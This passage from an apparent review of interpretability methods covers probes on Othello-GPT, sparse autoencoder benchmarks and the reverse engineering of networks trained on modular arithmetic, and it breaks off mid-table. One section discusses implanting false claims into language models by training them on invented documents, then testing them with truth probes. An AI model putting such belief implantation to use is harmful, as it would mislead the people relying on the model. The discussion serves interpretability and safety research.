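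Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, looked for structure in the probes themselves. Ordinary linear probes learn 192 separate directions, one for each state of each square. Their probe learns a vector $r_s$ for each square and a vector $f_c$ for each state, and scores a combination as

$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^{\top} B f_c ,$$

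where the matrix $B$ comes from the model's activations. It was 99% accurate with little more than half as many parameters.

The labels contained no information about which squares were adjacent, but about 60% of the nearest neighbours among the learned square vectors were adjacent on the board. Row and column distances explained 54% of the variation in the vectors' similarity. Some of that comes from the game and the design of the probe, since the figure was 24% when Lee and colleagues replaced the model's activations with random codes for the same boards. The remaining difference is good evidence of geometry that was not in the labels. However, the researchers built the split between squares and colours into the probe, and they acknowledge that one must know beforehand what structure to look for.

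Two studies used less information. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, began with labelled probes for three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, playing where nothing gets trapped, and playing where only the opponent could. They then tried a detector that needs no labelled violations. It measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next, adjusts for what is usual at that point in a legal game, and checks for a change around the suspect move. Given one illegal move and one legal one, it ranked them correctly about 68% of the time, compared with 94% for a probe trained to tell legal moves from illegal ones. Using SAE features instead of raw activations raised the 68% to about 75%. The detector doesn't identify which rule the player broke, and it needs a collection of legal games.

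Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, used no board labels. They trained seven language models on Othello and searched for a linear map from one model's activations to another's. Without matched examples, the similarity after mapping ranged from 72.6% to 97.2%, and they took this as evidence that the models had learned the same representation of the board. But they trained the models in this comparison on only 20,000 games, and with random games at that training size, the models made illegal moves 24% to 38% of the time. The two most similar models each made illegal moves about a third of the time. They clearly had something in common, but it may have been the order of moves or which squares are near each other rather than an accurate representation of the board.

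The table below applies the four degrees of foreknowledge to these results.

| Result | What the analysts specified beforehand | Degree |
|---|---|---|
| The model tracks the board (Li and colleagues) | The state of every square | 1 |
| It stores mine and yours (Nanda and colleagues; Hazineh and colleagues) | The same, with new labels | 1 |
| It represents flipped discs (Nanda and colleagues) | Which discs had flipped | 1 |
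| Legal moves come before the board late in games (Nanda and colleagues) | The opposite order | 4 |
| Neurons follow rules (Singh and colleagues) | A list of board features, but not the rules | 2 |
| Games share a representation (Chawla and colleagues) | The squares, but not how the games were related | 2 |
| Square vectors reflect the board's geometry (Lee and colleagues) | Squares and colours, but not their arrangement | 2 |
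| Probes identify rule violations (Cao and colleagues) | Three kinds of violation | 1 |
| Step length reveals illegal moves (Cao and colleagues) | That some moves were illegal, but not which rule they broke | 2 |
| Different models have similar activations (Yuan and Søgaard) | That they might share a board | 2 |

The second row is debatable because the encoding surprised anyone who had read the 2022 paper, but the probe confirmed an idea someone already had.

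### What a high probe score can hide

The random-label control described earlier detects probes that have memorised their examples, but not probes that get the answer from clues in the input, because those clues do predict the correct labels. Garg tested several well-known language-model probes for reliance on such clues by trying to predict the same labels from fragments of the text alone.

One earlier study had trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and social status from a chatbot's activations, with accuracies of 94% to 98%. Garg's classifiers, which used only the text, scored 92% to 98%. Language models had written the conversations while playing users with known attributes, so the text contained many hints. The chatbot may well represent its users, but the probes' accuracy isn't evidence that it does. Probes for the location of places in New York City had the same problem,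 since many of the names include a borough or a street number. But probes for places around the world explained 88% to 91% of the variation in location, compared with 61% for a baseline that used only spelling.

A probe can also find information that the model doesn't use. Hazineh and colleagues trained a single-layer Othello model, and linear probes could recover most of the board from its activations. Editing this internal representation of the board had little effect on the model's moves. In their eight-layer model, edits worked best in the middle layers and had no effect in the last two, even though probe accuracy was near its peak there.

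Singh and colleagues checked whether Othello-GPT keeps a second copy of the board, which would make deleting a direction a misleading test. They removed the directions their probes had found for each square and trained new probes on what was left. The new probes were 33% accurate, no better than guessing. This result rules out a second linear copy at the layer they tested, though a non-linear one could remain.

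Finally, a model can behave as if it doesn't represent the board even when a probe can read the board from it. Cao and colleagues describe earlier work by Keyon Vafa and others on an Othello model trained on championship games. When two different sequences of moves led to the same board, the model could accept a next move after one sequence and reject the same move after the other. When even a small share of its moves were replaced with other legal ones, it produced mostly invalid games.

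### Probing for facts that researchers implanted

The rules of Othello provided the ground truth for Othello-GPT, whereas researchers who use invented documents to implant a false claim in a language model choose the ground truth themselves. They then want to know whether the model represents the claim as true or has only learned to repeat it.

To test whether a model represents an implanted claim as true, an analyst can train a linear probe on ordinary statements labelled true or false, then apply it to the claim. *Believe It or Not* used these truth probes to assess how deeply claims had been implanted. It also tested whether the model applied a claim to related problems and whether it maintained the claim when challenged. Claims implanted by training the model on documents often passed these tests, and their representations resembled those of genuine knowledge. Simple prompting and direct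 edits to the model's weights did not implant claims as deeply. Document training was less effective for claims that contradict basic knowledge about the world. The model abandoned these claims more easily, and their representations were distinguishable from those of genuine facts.

The results depend on how well the truth probe works. Garg re-examined a set of these probes, which Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark had trained on ordinary facts. For statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, the wording alone predicted the right answer 97% to 99% of the time, so accuracy on those statements is little evidence that a probe detects truth. Testing the probe on a different subject is more useful. Probes trained on the number statements were 97% accurate on Spanish–English translations, where a classifier that had learned only the wording scored 49%.

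Probes trained on statements about which country a city is in transferred badly to negated versions of those statements, with 75% accuracy for one model and 37% for a larger one. A probe that had learned to recognise matching pairs of cities and countries would get every negated statement wrong, and the score below 50% suggests that something like this happened. Adding negated statements to the training data seems to help, since probes trained on both kinds of city statement were 96% and 99% accurate on negated statements about translations. Anyone probing an implanted claim should therefore test its negation as well.

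Implanted facts, unlike ordinary ones, let the analyst give the model the same sentence before and after the training, so its wording can't explain a change in the probe's score. Suppose a bridge opened in 1931 and the testbed's builder implants the year 1913. The probe gives the false sentence a 0.15 probability of being true before training and 0.85 afterwards, a rise of 0.70. If the probabilities for false sentences about other bridges also rise by 0.50, then that much of the change is general drift, and only 0.20 is specific to the implanted claim.

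The 0.20 would still be hard to interpret, because the probe might respond to how often the documents repeated the date, much as CCS found Alice's opinion when researchers wanted the truth. A builder could check this by training another copy on documents that mention 1913 just as often but attribute it to a guidebook's misprint. If the score rose by the same amount, the probe would be responding to repetition.

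A probe that classifies the implanted claims as true is correctly detecting what the model has absorbed, even though the claims are false. It would just as readily classify an error absorbed from ordinary training data as true. This limits microscope AI even if the probe works perfectly. People could use the probe to find out what a model has absorbed about an open question, but they would still need evidence from outside the model before accepting the answer.

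All of this work is at the first degree of foreknowledge, because the analyst supplies the claim and tests only how the model represents it. An analyst who knew only that someone had implanted a false claim about chemistry could run a truth probe on a long list of chemical statements, before and after the training, and examine the statements whose scores changed most. This second-degree search would require a copy of the original model, and it could find the claim only if a person or a language model had put it, or something close to it, on the list.

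## Feature-finding without labels, scored against lists of known features

SAEs find features without labels, but researchers need something to compare those features with to judge how good they are. On planted testbeds, they have usually used a list of known features, so an SAE's score still depends on whether it found what somebody expected.

### Coverage and board reconstruction

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 SAEs on each of two game models. One was the original Othello-GPT. The other has the same design but was trained on 16 million human chess games, and it predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time. The SAEs received activations from the sixth of the models' eight layers and no information about the board.

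To score the SAEs, the researchers listed yes-or-no properties of the board. The first chess list has 768 properties, one for whether each of the 12 kinds of piece is on each of the 64 squares. Othello has 128 such properties. A second chess list covers strategic properties, such as whether the player to move is in check or can attack two major pieces at once (a fork). The researchers chose these using their own knowledge of chess and an earlier study of AlphaZero.

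An SAE feature has a numerical strength, so it needs a cut-off before it can answer a yes-or-no question. Karvonen and colleagues count a feature as on when it exceeds some fraction $t$ of its highest value. Its precision for a property is the share of "on" positions in which the property holds, and its recall is the share of positions with the property in which the feature is on. The F1 score combines the two:

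$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} .$$

Coverage is the average, over all the properties $g$ in the catalogue $\mathcal{G}$, of the best F1 score that any feature $f_i$ achieves at any cut-off:

$$\text{Cov} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{G}|} \sum_{g \in \mathcal{G}} \max_{t} \max_{i} F_1(f_i, t;\, g) .$$

Coverage gives no credit for unexpected findings and no penalty for false ones. Suppose a catalogue has four properties, for which the best F1 scores are 0.9, 0.8, 0.1 and 0.0. Coverage is $1.8 / 4 = 0.45$. If the SAE also has a feature that perfectly detects a fifth, unlisted property, coverage is still 0.45. Adding a thousand meaningless features wouldn't change it either. But if a researcher notices the feature for the fifth property and adds that property to the catalogue, coverage rises to $2.8 / 5 = 0.56$, although the SAE hasn't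 changed.

Board reconstruction measures how much of the whole board one can rebuild from the features. The researchers first use 1,000 games to find, for each property, the features that indicate it with a precision of at least 0.95. On another 1,000 games, they predict each property by the rule

$$P_g(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if any of these features is on for activation } x, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

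They then compare the predicted board $P(x)$ with the real board $b$ and average over the test positions $\mathcal{D}$:

$$\text{Rec} = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|} \sum_{x \in \mathcal{D}} \max_t F_1(P(x);\, b) .$$

Coverage and reconstruction treat combinations of pieces differently. A feature that is on only when white has both a pawn on e4 and a knight on f3 has high precision for each piece but low recall, because either piece is often there without the other. Such a feature helps reconstruct the board but adds little to coverage. SAEs learn many features like this, so reconstruction scores are higher than coverage scores. The best scores for pieces on squares were as follows.

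| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on an untrained game model | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained game model | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probes on the trained game model | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

(A breakdown by property in the same paper has lower figures for the chess board, with coverage of 0.41 and reconstruction of 0.67.)

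The SAEs clearly found much of the board without board labels. The first row is a null model, which shows how well a method scores when there is nothing to find. It shows that the results don't come merely from choosing the best of several thousand features. Karvonen and colleagues also left out chess pieces on their starting squares, because the move number is enough to guess these early in a game. An SAE on the first layer, which holds very little information about the board, had a reconstruction score of 0.52 with those pieces included and 0.01 without them.

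Strategic properties were harder. The best coverage was 1.00 for being in check but only 0.38 for forks and 0.33 for pins, where a piece can't move without exposing its king. Linear probes scored just 0.68 and 0.67 on forks and pins, so the SAEs' low coverage may be partly because the model doesn't represent these properties clearly.

When scored against the catalogue, SAEs with 8,192 features had higher coverage and rebuilt the board more accurately than those with 4,096. They looked no better on reconstruction error and sparsity, the usual label-free measures.

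### Features that match nothing on the list

Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are "sensitive to researcher preconceptions" and that the catalogue may leave out important features or strategic ideas. The history of Othello-GPT suggests how much this could matter. Their Othello catalogue labelled discs "mine" and "yours", an encoding researchers had learned from probes the year before. The 2022 labels were "black" and "white". An SAE might well have led someone to the better encoding in 2022, since SAE features in these models typically describe the board from the point of view of the player to move, but its coverage score against the 2022 labels would have been mediocre. On positions from both players' turns, a flawless feature for "my disc on D3" would have detected about half the black discs on D3, and about half the discs it detected would have been black, giving it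 an F1 score of about 0.5 for "black disc on D3".

Karvonen and colleagues call many of the SAE features "uninteresting, surface-level" properties of the input, such as the presence of a certain piece of text. They don't say how many features matched no listed property, but there must have been many. At most 768 of an SAE's 4,096 features can be the best match for a piece on a square, so at least 3,328 have no effect on that coverage score. Some of these will be duplicates or combinations of listed properties, and some will be meaningless. Others could be chess concepts that nobody thought to list, and the score can't separate these groups.

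The researchers examined some features by eye. One was active whenever a rook threatened a queen, wherever the two pieces stood. Another was active for a knight on e7 when white was about to move and for a knight on e2 when black was. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that it represents an opponent's knight on the e-file, one square from the opponent's back row.

This second feature is a small piece of unanticipated structure. The researchers scored features only on positions where white was about to move, and in those positions this one indicates a black knight on e7, which is in the catalogue. It could have received a perfect score without anyone learning that it also worked from the other side of the board.

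The coverage formula also uses labels to pick the best feature and cut-off for each property. An analyst without labels would have the same 4,096 features but wouldn't know which few hundred were worth examining.

### Planted directions and the rare ones SAEs miss

A chess model might have real features that aren't on the list of known ones, but the list for synthetic activations is complete because researchers build the activations from it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* used 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space as its known features. Each sample was a sum of about 20 of them with varying strengths. The researchers gave every SAE the correct number of features and level of sparsity, which nobody could do for a real model. They counted a known direction as recovered if some SAE direction had a cosine similarity above 0.8 with it, where 1 means the same direction and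 0 means a right angle.

In the easier version, every direction was equally common. An SAE design called TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest coefficients for each sample, recovered 99.9% of the 3,200 directions. BatchTopK, which fixes only the average number over a batch of samples, recovered 3, though it still explained about 67% of the variance in the data. The researchers attribute TopK's success to its stricter constraint, which leaves training less room to find other ways to reconstruct the data.

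In the more realistic version, the most common directions appeared in about one sample in 16 and the rarest in about one in 300,000. All four designs now explained 71% of the variance. TopK recovered 43% of the directions, and the other three recovered only 7% to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

A short calculation shows why training favours common directions. The frequencies $p$ were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, from $p_{\min} = 10^{-5.5}$ to $p_{\max} = 10^{-1.2}$. On such a scale, the directions with frequencies between $p_1$ and $p_2$ account for a share

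$$\frac{p_2 - p_1}{p_{\max} - p_{\min}}$$

of all the occurrences in the data. The commonest 8% of directions have frequencies above about 0.029, or one sample in 35, and account for 55% of occurrences. The rarest half have frequencies below about 0.00045, or one sample in 2,200, and account for 0.7%. An SAE could ignore 1,600 of the 3,200 directions and its reconstruction would hardly suffer.

This is a serious weakness in a tool for discovery, because people have had the most chances to notice common features. Doctors would probably have spotted an early sign of disease that appears in one patient in 35, but a sign that appears in one in 2,000 is more likely to be new to them, and an SAE is more likely to miss it. An analyst could train the SAE on data in which the rare sign is more frequent, but would first need some idea of which patients to include. The weakness matters less for an unexpected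 encoding or algorithm, which the model may use on every input, as with the mine-and-yours encoding, which affects every disc on the board.

TopK had no such advantage on real language models in the researchers' tests, and they suspect that its success was an artefact of the simple synthetic data. But TopK also recovered features best when they tried the same four designs on *SynthSAEBench*, which has more complicated data. With 20 coefficients per sample, the average similarity between a true direction and its closest match was 0.64 for TopK and between 0.31 and 0.44 for the others.

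In that benchmark, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso made some features tend to occur together and arranged others in hierarchies, just as any text about golden retrievers is also about dogs. In their own tests, the best SAE design had an F1 score of about 0.88 at detecting the features it had learned, while supervised probes for the 4,096 most common features scored 0.974. This comparison slightly favors the SAEs, because their score is averaged over the SAE's own features and so excludes any planted feature that the SAE missed. The SAEs had room for only 4,096 of the 16,384 planted features, so even with a perfect score, at least 12,288 would have no SAE feature of their own. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose this small size because they expect SAEs on real language models to be too small as well.

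Good reconstruction was misleading here too. Matching pursuit, a design that selects features one at a time, reproduced the data best but recovered the planted features poorly. When the researchers made the planted directions overlap more, its reconstructions improved and its recovery got worse, because it was using accidental overlaps between directions to reconstruct the data.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso say the most important limitation of their benchmark is "unknown unknowns", features of real networks that they hadn't thought to model. Even with complete knowledge of the synthetic data, researchers can score methods only on the kinds of structure that the benchmark's builder imagined.

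### How well a partly random SAE scores

On real language models, researchers have to judge SAEs by indirect measures, such as whether people can make sense of their features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* tests how much of a good score depends on the SAE learning its features. It trains SAEs with one part held at or near random values. This null model differs from the untrained chess network because the language model is fully trained and the SAE is partly random.

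There were three versions. One fixed the SAE's directions at random. Another let each direction move as long as it kept a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The third fixed the encoder, which determines when each feature is active. The results below are for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features, trained on a middle layer of Google's small language model Gemma-2-2B.

| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Single-feature detection | Causal editing |
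|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Directions kept near random values | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Directions fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Single-feature detection measures how accurately one well-chosen feature identifies a named concept, such as positive sentiment. Guessing would score 0.5. Causal editing tests whether changing some of the SAE's coefficients can alter one fact about a subject without changing others. After a successful edit, the model might place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak.

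The researchers also measured how easy the features were to describe. They had one language model describe each feature and another use the description to guess which new texts would activate it. The guesses were 90% accurate for the fully trained SAE and 88% accurate for the one whose directions stayed near random values. Features in the partly random SAEs had descriptions as specific as "time-related expressions indicating future events and deadlines".

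The abstract's claim that the baselines "match" trained SAEs is a little strong, and it relies on taking the best of the three baselines separately for each measure. Across two language models and three layers, trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for single-feature detection and 20 of 30 for causal editing. Shi and colleagues point out that the baselines still contain trained parts, and that the editing scores at the other two layers were all close to 0.5, where the test can't distinguish much. They also cite work by Aleksandar Makelov and others on a more specific editing task, in which an SAE with random directions did much worse than trained ones. Training clearly helps, but a high score on these measures is poor evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

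The SAE with nearly random directions is the strongest example of this. Its features were easy to describe, even though the chance that any of its 73,728 directions could reach a particular true feature in a space of 2,304 dimensions is less than one in $10^{315}$. The researchers suggest that in such a large dictionary, some directions will follow almost any broad concept by accident. Checking a feature against a list at least shows whether it matches something known to be there. Someone looking for the unexpected often has little more than a convincing description to go on, and features from a partly random SAE also get convincing descriptions.

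### Unreliable scores and features that don't reappear

Some of the indirect measures are unreliable. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examines measures from SAEBench, the standard collection of SAE tests. In one test, Chanin built a perfect SAE for the synthetic data of *SynthSAEBench*, using the 4,096 most common planted directions and their exact strengths. It scored below 11 of 35 trained SAEs on a measure called spurious correlation removal. On a real language model, scores on this measure and another called targeted probe perturbation could get worse as training went on, and Chanin recommends using neither.

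Accuracy at detecting known concepts from a few features was a better guide to true quality, but it stopped distinguishing between good SAEs. At the standard setting, nearly every trained SAE detected single planted features with more than 99% accuracy, while the average similarity between each SAE's directions and the planted ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. An SAE can therefore pass a test on known concepts even when its directions differ substantially from the planted ones.

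Chanin couldn't check description quality this way because synthetic directions have no meaning to describe. Description quality is the measure most relevant to an open-ended search, so that measure has no test against a known answer.

SAE features also tend to fail the minimum requirement mentioned earlier, that a second training run should find them again. Chanin cites Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose, who found that only about 30% of features reappear when training starts from different random values. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) varied the amount of training data instead. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, they compared SAEs trained on 5 million to 50 million tokens (words or parts of words) with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. They counted a feature as shared if comparing encoders and comparing decoders gave the same best match in the reference SAE,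 with a similarity above 0.7 on both.

For BatchTopK on Gemma-2-2B, 2% of features met this standard at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference with far less data. Even at 5 million tokens, 67% of features met the looser requirement of having the same best partner, but the two features in such a pair can represent quite different things. In one pair from another SAE design, the smaller run's feature responded to the word "average" and statistical expressions, while its partner in the reference responded to mathematical formatting.

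Ghosh and colleagues also describe a more reassuring result by Gleb Gerasimov and others. Features that change from run to run contribute little to reconstruction or prediction, and together they occupy much the same small regions of activation space each time. The runs may be finding the same information and dividing it up differently. Discarding every feature that fails to reappear would still be risky. Rare features also contribute little to reconstruction, as the synthetic data showed, so a filter that removes noise could remove the more interesting discoveries too.

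### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

Peng and colleagues think much of the pessimism about SAEs comes from testing them on the wrong task. They argue that SAEs do poorly on tasks where the concept is an input, specified beforehand ("Does this text mention dogs?"), but well on tasks where the concept is the output ("What makes people click on a headline?").

The negative results they discuss all come from tasks that start with a given concept. Subhash Kantamneni and others tested SAEs on 113 classification tasks, such as deciding whether a name belongs to a basketball player. Classifiers using SAE features did no better than those using the original activations, even when training examples were scarce or some labels were wrong. Zhengxuan Wu and others used 500 concepts and found that four simpler methods detected them better than SAEs did, including an ordinary probe and asking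 a language model. Prompting and further training also worked better than turning up an SAE feature when the goal was to make a model mention a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. After results like these, an interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that it would give SAE research a lower priority.

These failures have simple explanations. An SAE's copy of an activation loses some information, so a classifier that uses the copy has less to work with, and language models are already good at following an instruction to mention something. But neither a classifier trained on the original activations nor a prompt helps a person who can't name the concept. For tasks where the concepts are the output, Peng and colleagues point to studies in which SAEs suggested hypotheses about text or revealed intermediate steps in a language model's work. They don't rule out that SAEs will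 get better at tasks involving known concepts, and they cite some recent successes.

The distinction also explains what is odd about coverage. Karvonen and colleagues gave their SAEs an output task, to find whatever structure the activations contained, but scored them on an input task, how well they detected 768 named properties, which was bound to favor probes. Probes also did better in the synthetic tests, where they had labels and reached an F1 score of 0.974, while SAEs reached 0.88 without labels. These results fit the first half of the argument, and they don't count against the second half, because a probe can't suggest a concept.

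The recovery results are harder to reconcile with the second half. An SAE can't output a concept that isn't in its dictionary, and at realistic frequencies three of the four designs missed more than 90% of the planted directions. Finding more unknown concepts than a probe does is a weak argument for SAEs if they still miss most of them.

Peng and colleagues answer part of this by pointing out that once an SAE has suggested a concept, people can check it without the SAE. Suppose a feature leads a researcher to hypothesize that surprising headlines get more clicks. The researcher can have people or a language model label fresh headlines as surprising or not, and compare the clicks. This comparison is valid even if the feature missed half the surprising headlines or its direction was nearly random. But in detection or steering, an unreliable feature directly spoils the result.

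This deals well with the problem of false discoveries. It also makes the random baselines less damaging for research about the world, since even a random direction can lead to a true hypothesis. But the check has to use new data, because an analyst who tests 16,384 features against an outcome that none of them predicts, and accepts any result that chance would produce one time in 20, will accept about 800 of them. The check also requires a description that a labeller can apply, which excludes concepts that people have no words for.

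Checking the candidates an SAE yields does not reveal the concepts it missed. Suppose a model of patient records relies on 100 signs of a disease that are unknown to doctors, and an SAE yields 48 candidates, of which 8 are real. Careful checking would eliminate the 40 false candidates and leave 8 new signs, which would be a major success for microscope AI, but the results would give no indication of the other 92. Doctors could rely on the 8 signs, but if a similar search found nothing, they could not conclude that the model used no signs unknown to them.

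Whether the check is enough also depends on the question. Fresh patient records can show that a sign predicts the disease, which may be all a doctor needs. Showing that the model uses the sign still requires intervening on the model.

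## Reverse engineering of small networks trained on arithmetic

Researchers have worked out, largely by hand, the algorithms that some small networks learn when trained on arithmetic. They knew the right answer to every problem but not how the networks reached it, and several of the algorithms surprised them. Because these algorithms are now known, researchers can use the networks to check whether a method finds a network's algorithm, which they can't do with only a list of known features.

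### Addition on a circle

Modular addition wraps around like the hours on a clock, so 8 + 6 = 2 (mod 12). In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. The network soon memorised its training data, which was 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, but its accuracy on the other pairs stayed low for about 10,000 passes through that data before rising to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, and the team reverse-engineered the network to explain it.

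Tom Lieberum found the first clue when he noticed that the network's activations rose and fell in regular waves as an input number increased. The team then applied a Fourier transform, which rewrites a list of values as a sum of waves. Of 56 possible frequencies, the network used six to represent its inputs, and only five of those mattered later on. Neel Nanda still had to study the weights for a week and a half to work out what the waves were for, and he said on the podcast AXRP (2023) that the algorithm was "emphatically not obvious in foresight".

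The network places each number on a circle and adds by rotating. At frequency $k$, the number $a$ sits at the angle $wa$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$. The network represents the cosine and sine of this angle for both inputs and combines them:

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb),$$

$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb).$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ the score

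$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc),$$

which is highest when $c$ is the right answer.

On a circle of 12 numbers, each step is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°. The cosine and sine are $-0.5$ and $-0.87$ for 8, and $-1$ and $0$ for 6. For the sum of 8 and 6, the formulas give a cosine of $(-0.5)(-1) - (-0.87)(0) = 0.5$ and a sine of $(-0.87)(-1) + (-0.5)(0) = 0.87$. That point is at 60°, the position of 2. The answer 2 scores 1, its neighbours 1 and 3 score 0.87, and 8, on the opposite side, scores $-1$.

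The correct answer leads its neighbours by only 0.13, which is why the network uses several frequencies. On a second circle with steps of 150°, the neighbours 1 and 3 score $-0.87$. Their average score over both circles is 0, and the highest-scoring wrong answers are now 0 and 4, with an average of 0.5.

Several tests supported this account. Five cosine terms, one per frequency, explained 95% of the variation in the network's output scores. Deleting any of the five frequencies from the output made the network noticeably worse, while deleting everything else reduced its loss by 70%.

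Nanda and colleagues also used the algorithm to explain the grokking, which they could not have done from the network's outputs alone. They tracked the rotation method's development during training by measuring how well the network did with only the five frequencies. The method formed gradually between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. That performance jumped later, when the network lost its memorised answers.

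This is a clear case of an unanticipated algorithm. Nanda had no list of candidates that included it, and a supervised probe for the sum $a + b$ would not have revealed it. However, Nanda mentioned in the interview that a researcher at DeepMind had independently thought of the same algorithm, so it didn't take a unique insight.

### Clock, pizza and remainders

The rotation method requires multiplying quantities that come from two different inputs. A transformer's attention, which moves information between positions, can help because the amount it moves depends on the inputs. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) called the rotation method the Clock and trained a network with fixed attention to add modulo 59. The network still learned to add, and its representations of the numbers still lay on circles. But the right answer's score depended on how far apart the two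 inputs were, which it would not do if the network were using the Clock.

They proposed that the network uses a different algorithm, the Pizza, which averages the two points instead of rotating one by the other. For 8 and 6 on the circle of 12, the average of $(-0.5, -0.87)$ and $(-1, 0)$ is $(-0.75, -0.43)$, a point inside the circle at 210°. The midpoints of other pairs that add up to 2 lie on the same line through the centre. For 1 and 1 the midpoint is at 30°, and for 5 and 9 it is at 210° but closer to the centre. Each answer has its own line, and the points nearest to that line form two opposite slices of the pizza. The resulting score is

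$$\left|\cos\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right| \cos(w(a+b-c)) .$$

The right answer scores 0.87 for 8 + 6 but 0.5 for 5 + 9. For 4 + 10, the two points are directly opposite each other, so their average is the centre and every answer scores 0.

The network makes up for this weakness by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. When the researchers kept only one circle, the network got 32.8% of sums right. With three circles, it got 91.4% right. On isolated circles, the Pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in the output scores and the Clock formula about 75%.

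In 2025 another team argued that both algorithms are versions of a single procedure based on remainders. According to the Chinese Remainder Theorem, the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 identify any number from 0 to 11. For example, 8 + 6 is 14, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by either 3 or 4. Between 0 and 11, the numbers with remainder 2 are 2, 5, 8 and 11 when dividing by 3, and 2, 6 and 10 when dividing by 4. Only 2 is in both sets. Mathematicians call these sets cosets, and a neuron can pick one out if its wave repeats every three or four numbers.

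A prime such as 59 doesn't split up in this way. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025) report in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* that each neuron is instead active on an approximate coset, a run of numbers that lie close together on its own circle. Neurons with different frequencies favour different runs, and the right answer is the number they all favour. The researchers proved that the number of frequencies needed for the right answer to lead comfortably grows only with the logarithm of the modulus. The networks they trained followed this pattern.

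The researchers first hypothesized that networks would learn the exact theorem whenever the modulus could be factored. Early results looked promising, but many networks learned only one frequency that divided the modulus, alongside others that didn't. The neurons for both kinds of frequency behaved alike, so the researchers dropped the requirement that the cosets be exact.

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues then examined networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Clock and the Pizza (*On the geometry and topology of representations*, 2025). For the neurons of one frequency, both networks had the disc-shaped arrangement of inputs expected of the Pizza, and two dimensions explained more than 99% of the variation. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues concluded that the Clock representation, as defined in the 2023 comparison, doesn't arise naturally in practice.

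Much of the original discovery still holds, including the circles, the small number of frequencies and the form of the output scores. The revision changes the account of how the network combines its two inputs. The 2023 deletions tested which frequencies the network needs and what its neurons produce, and a network could pass those tests using either method of combining inputs.

### Multiplication in the wrong terms

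Analyzing a network with the wrong waves can also hide its algorithm. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) describes a network trained on modular multiplication that seemed to use every frequency about equally, unlike the networks trained on addition. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this to a Fourier transform designed for addition. Under the transform designed for multiplication, the network's representation of its inputs was sparse, and its neurons fell into clear groups by frequency.

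The network turns multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1, so 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$. To multiply 2 by 6, one can add the exponents to get $3^5$, which is 5. A network that represents each number by its exponent can multiply by adding exponents on a circle. As with the labels "mine" and "yours" in Othello, an encoding that looked complicated became simple when described in the right terms. An analyst who had tried only the usual transform could reasonably have concluded that there was no simple algorithm.

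### Shuffles, subgroups and cosets

Three teams have studied the same kind of network, trained to multiply permutations, and each explained it differently. A permutation is a reordering, such as a shuffle of cards, and multiplying two permutations means doing one after the other. Three cards, A, B and C, have six possible orders: ABC, BAC, ACB, BCA, CAB and CBA. Each order stands for the shuffle that produces it from ABC.

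A subgroup is a set of shuffles in which doing any two in a row gives a shuffle in the set. The two shuffles that leave C in last place, ABC and BAC, are a subgroup. Following each of them with a swap of the last two cards gives ACB and BCA, the two shuffles that put C in the middle. These two form a coset of the subgroup, and CAB and CBA form another. Sorting the shuffles by which card ends up last gives a different set of cosets.

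The even shuffles are another subgroup. A shuffle is even if it takes an even number of swaps and odd otherwise, so ABC, BCA and CAB are even and the other three are odd. As with adding even and odd numbers, combining two shuffles of the same kind makes an even shuffle, and combining two of different kinds makes an odd one.

A single neuron can do part of this calculation. Suppose it adds $+1$ for an even left input and $-1$ for an odd one, and does the opposite for the right input. Like the other neurons in these networks, it replaces a negative total with zero.

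| Left input | Right input | Total | Neuron's output | Combined shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Even | $1 - 1 = 0$ | 0 | Even |
| Odd | Odd | $-1 + 1 = 0$ | 0 | Even |
| Even | Odd | $1 + 1 = 2$ | 2 | Odd |
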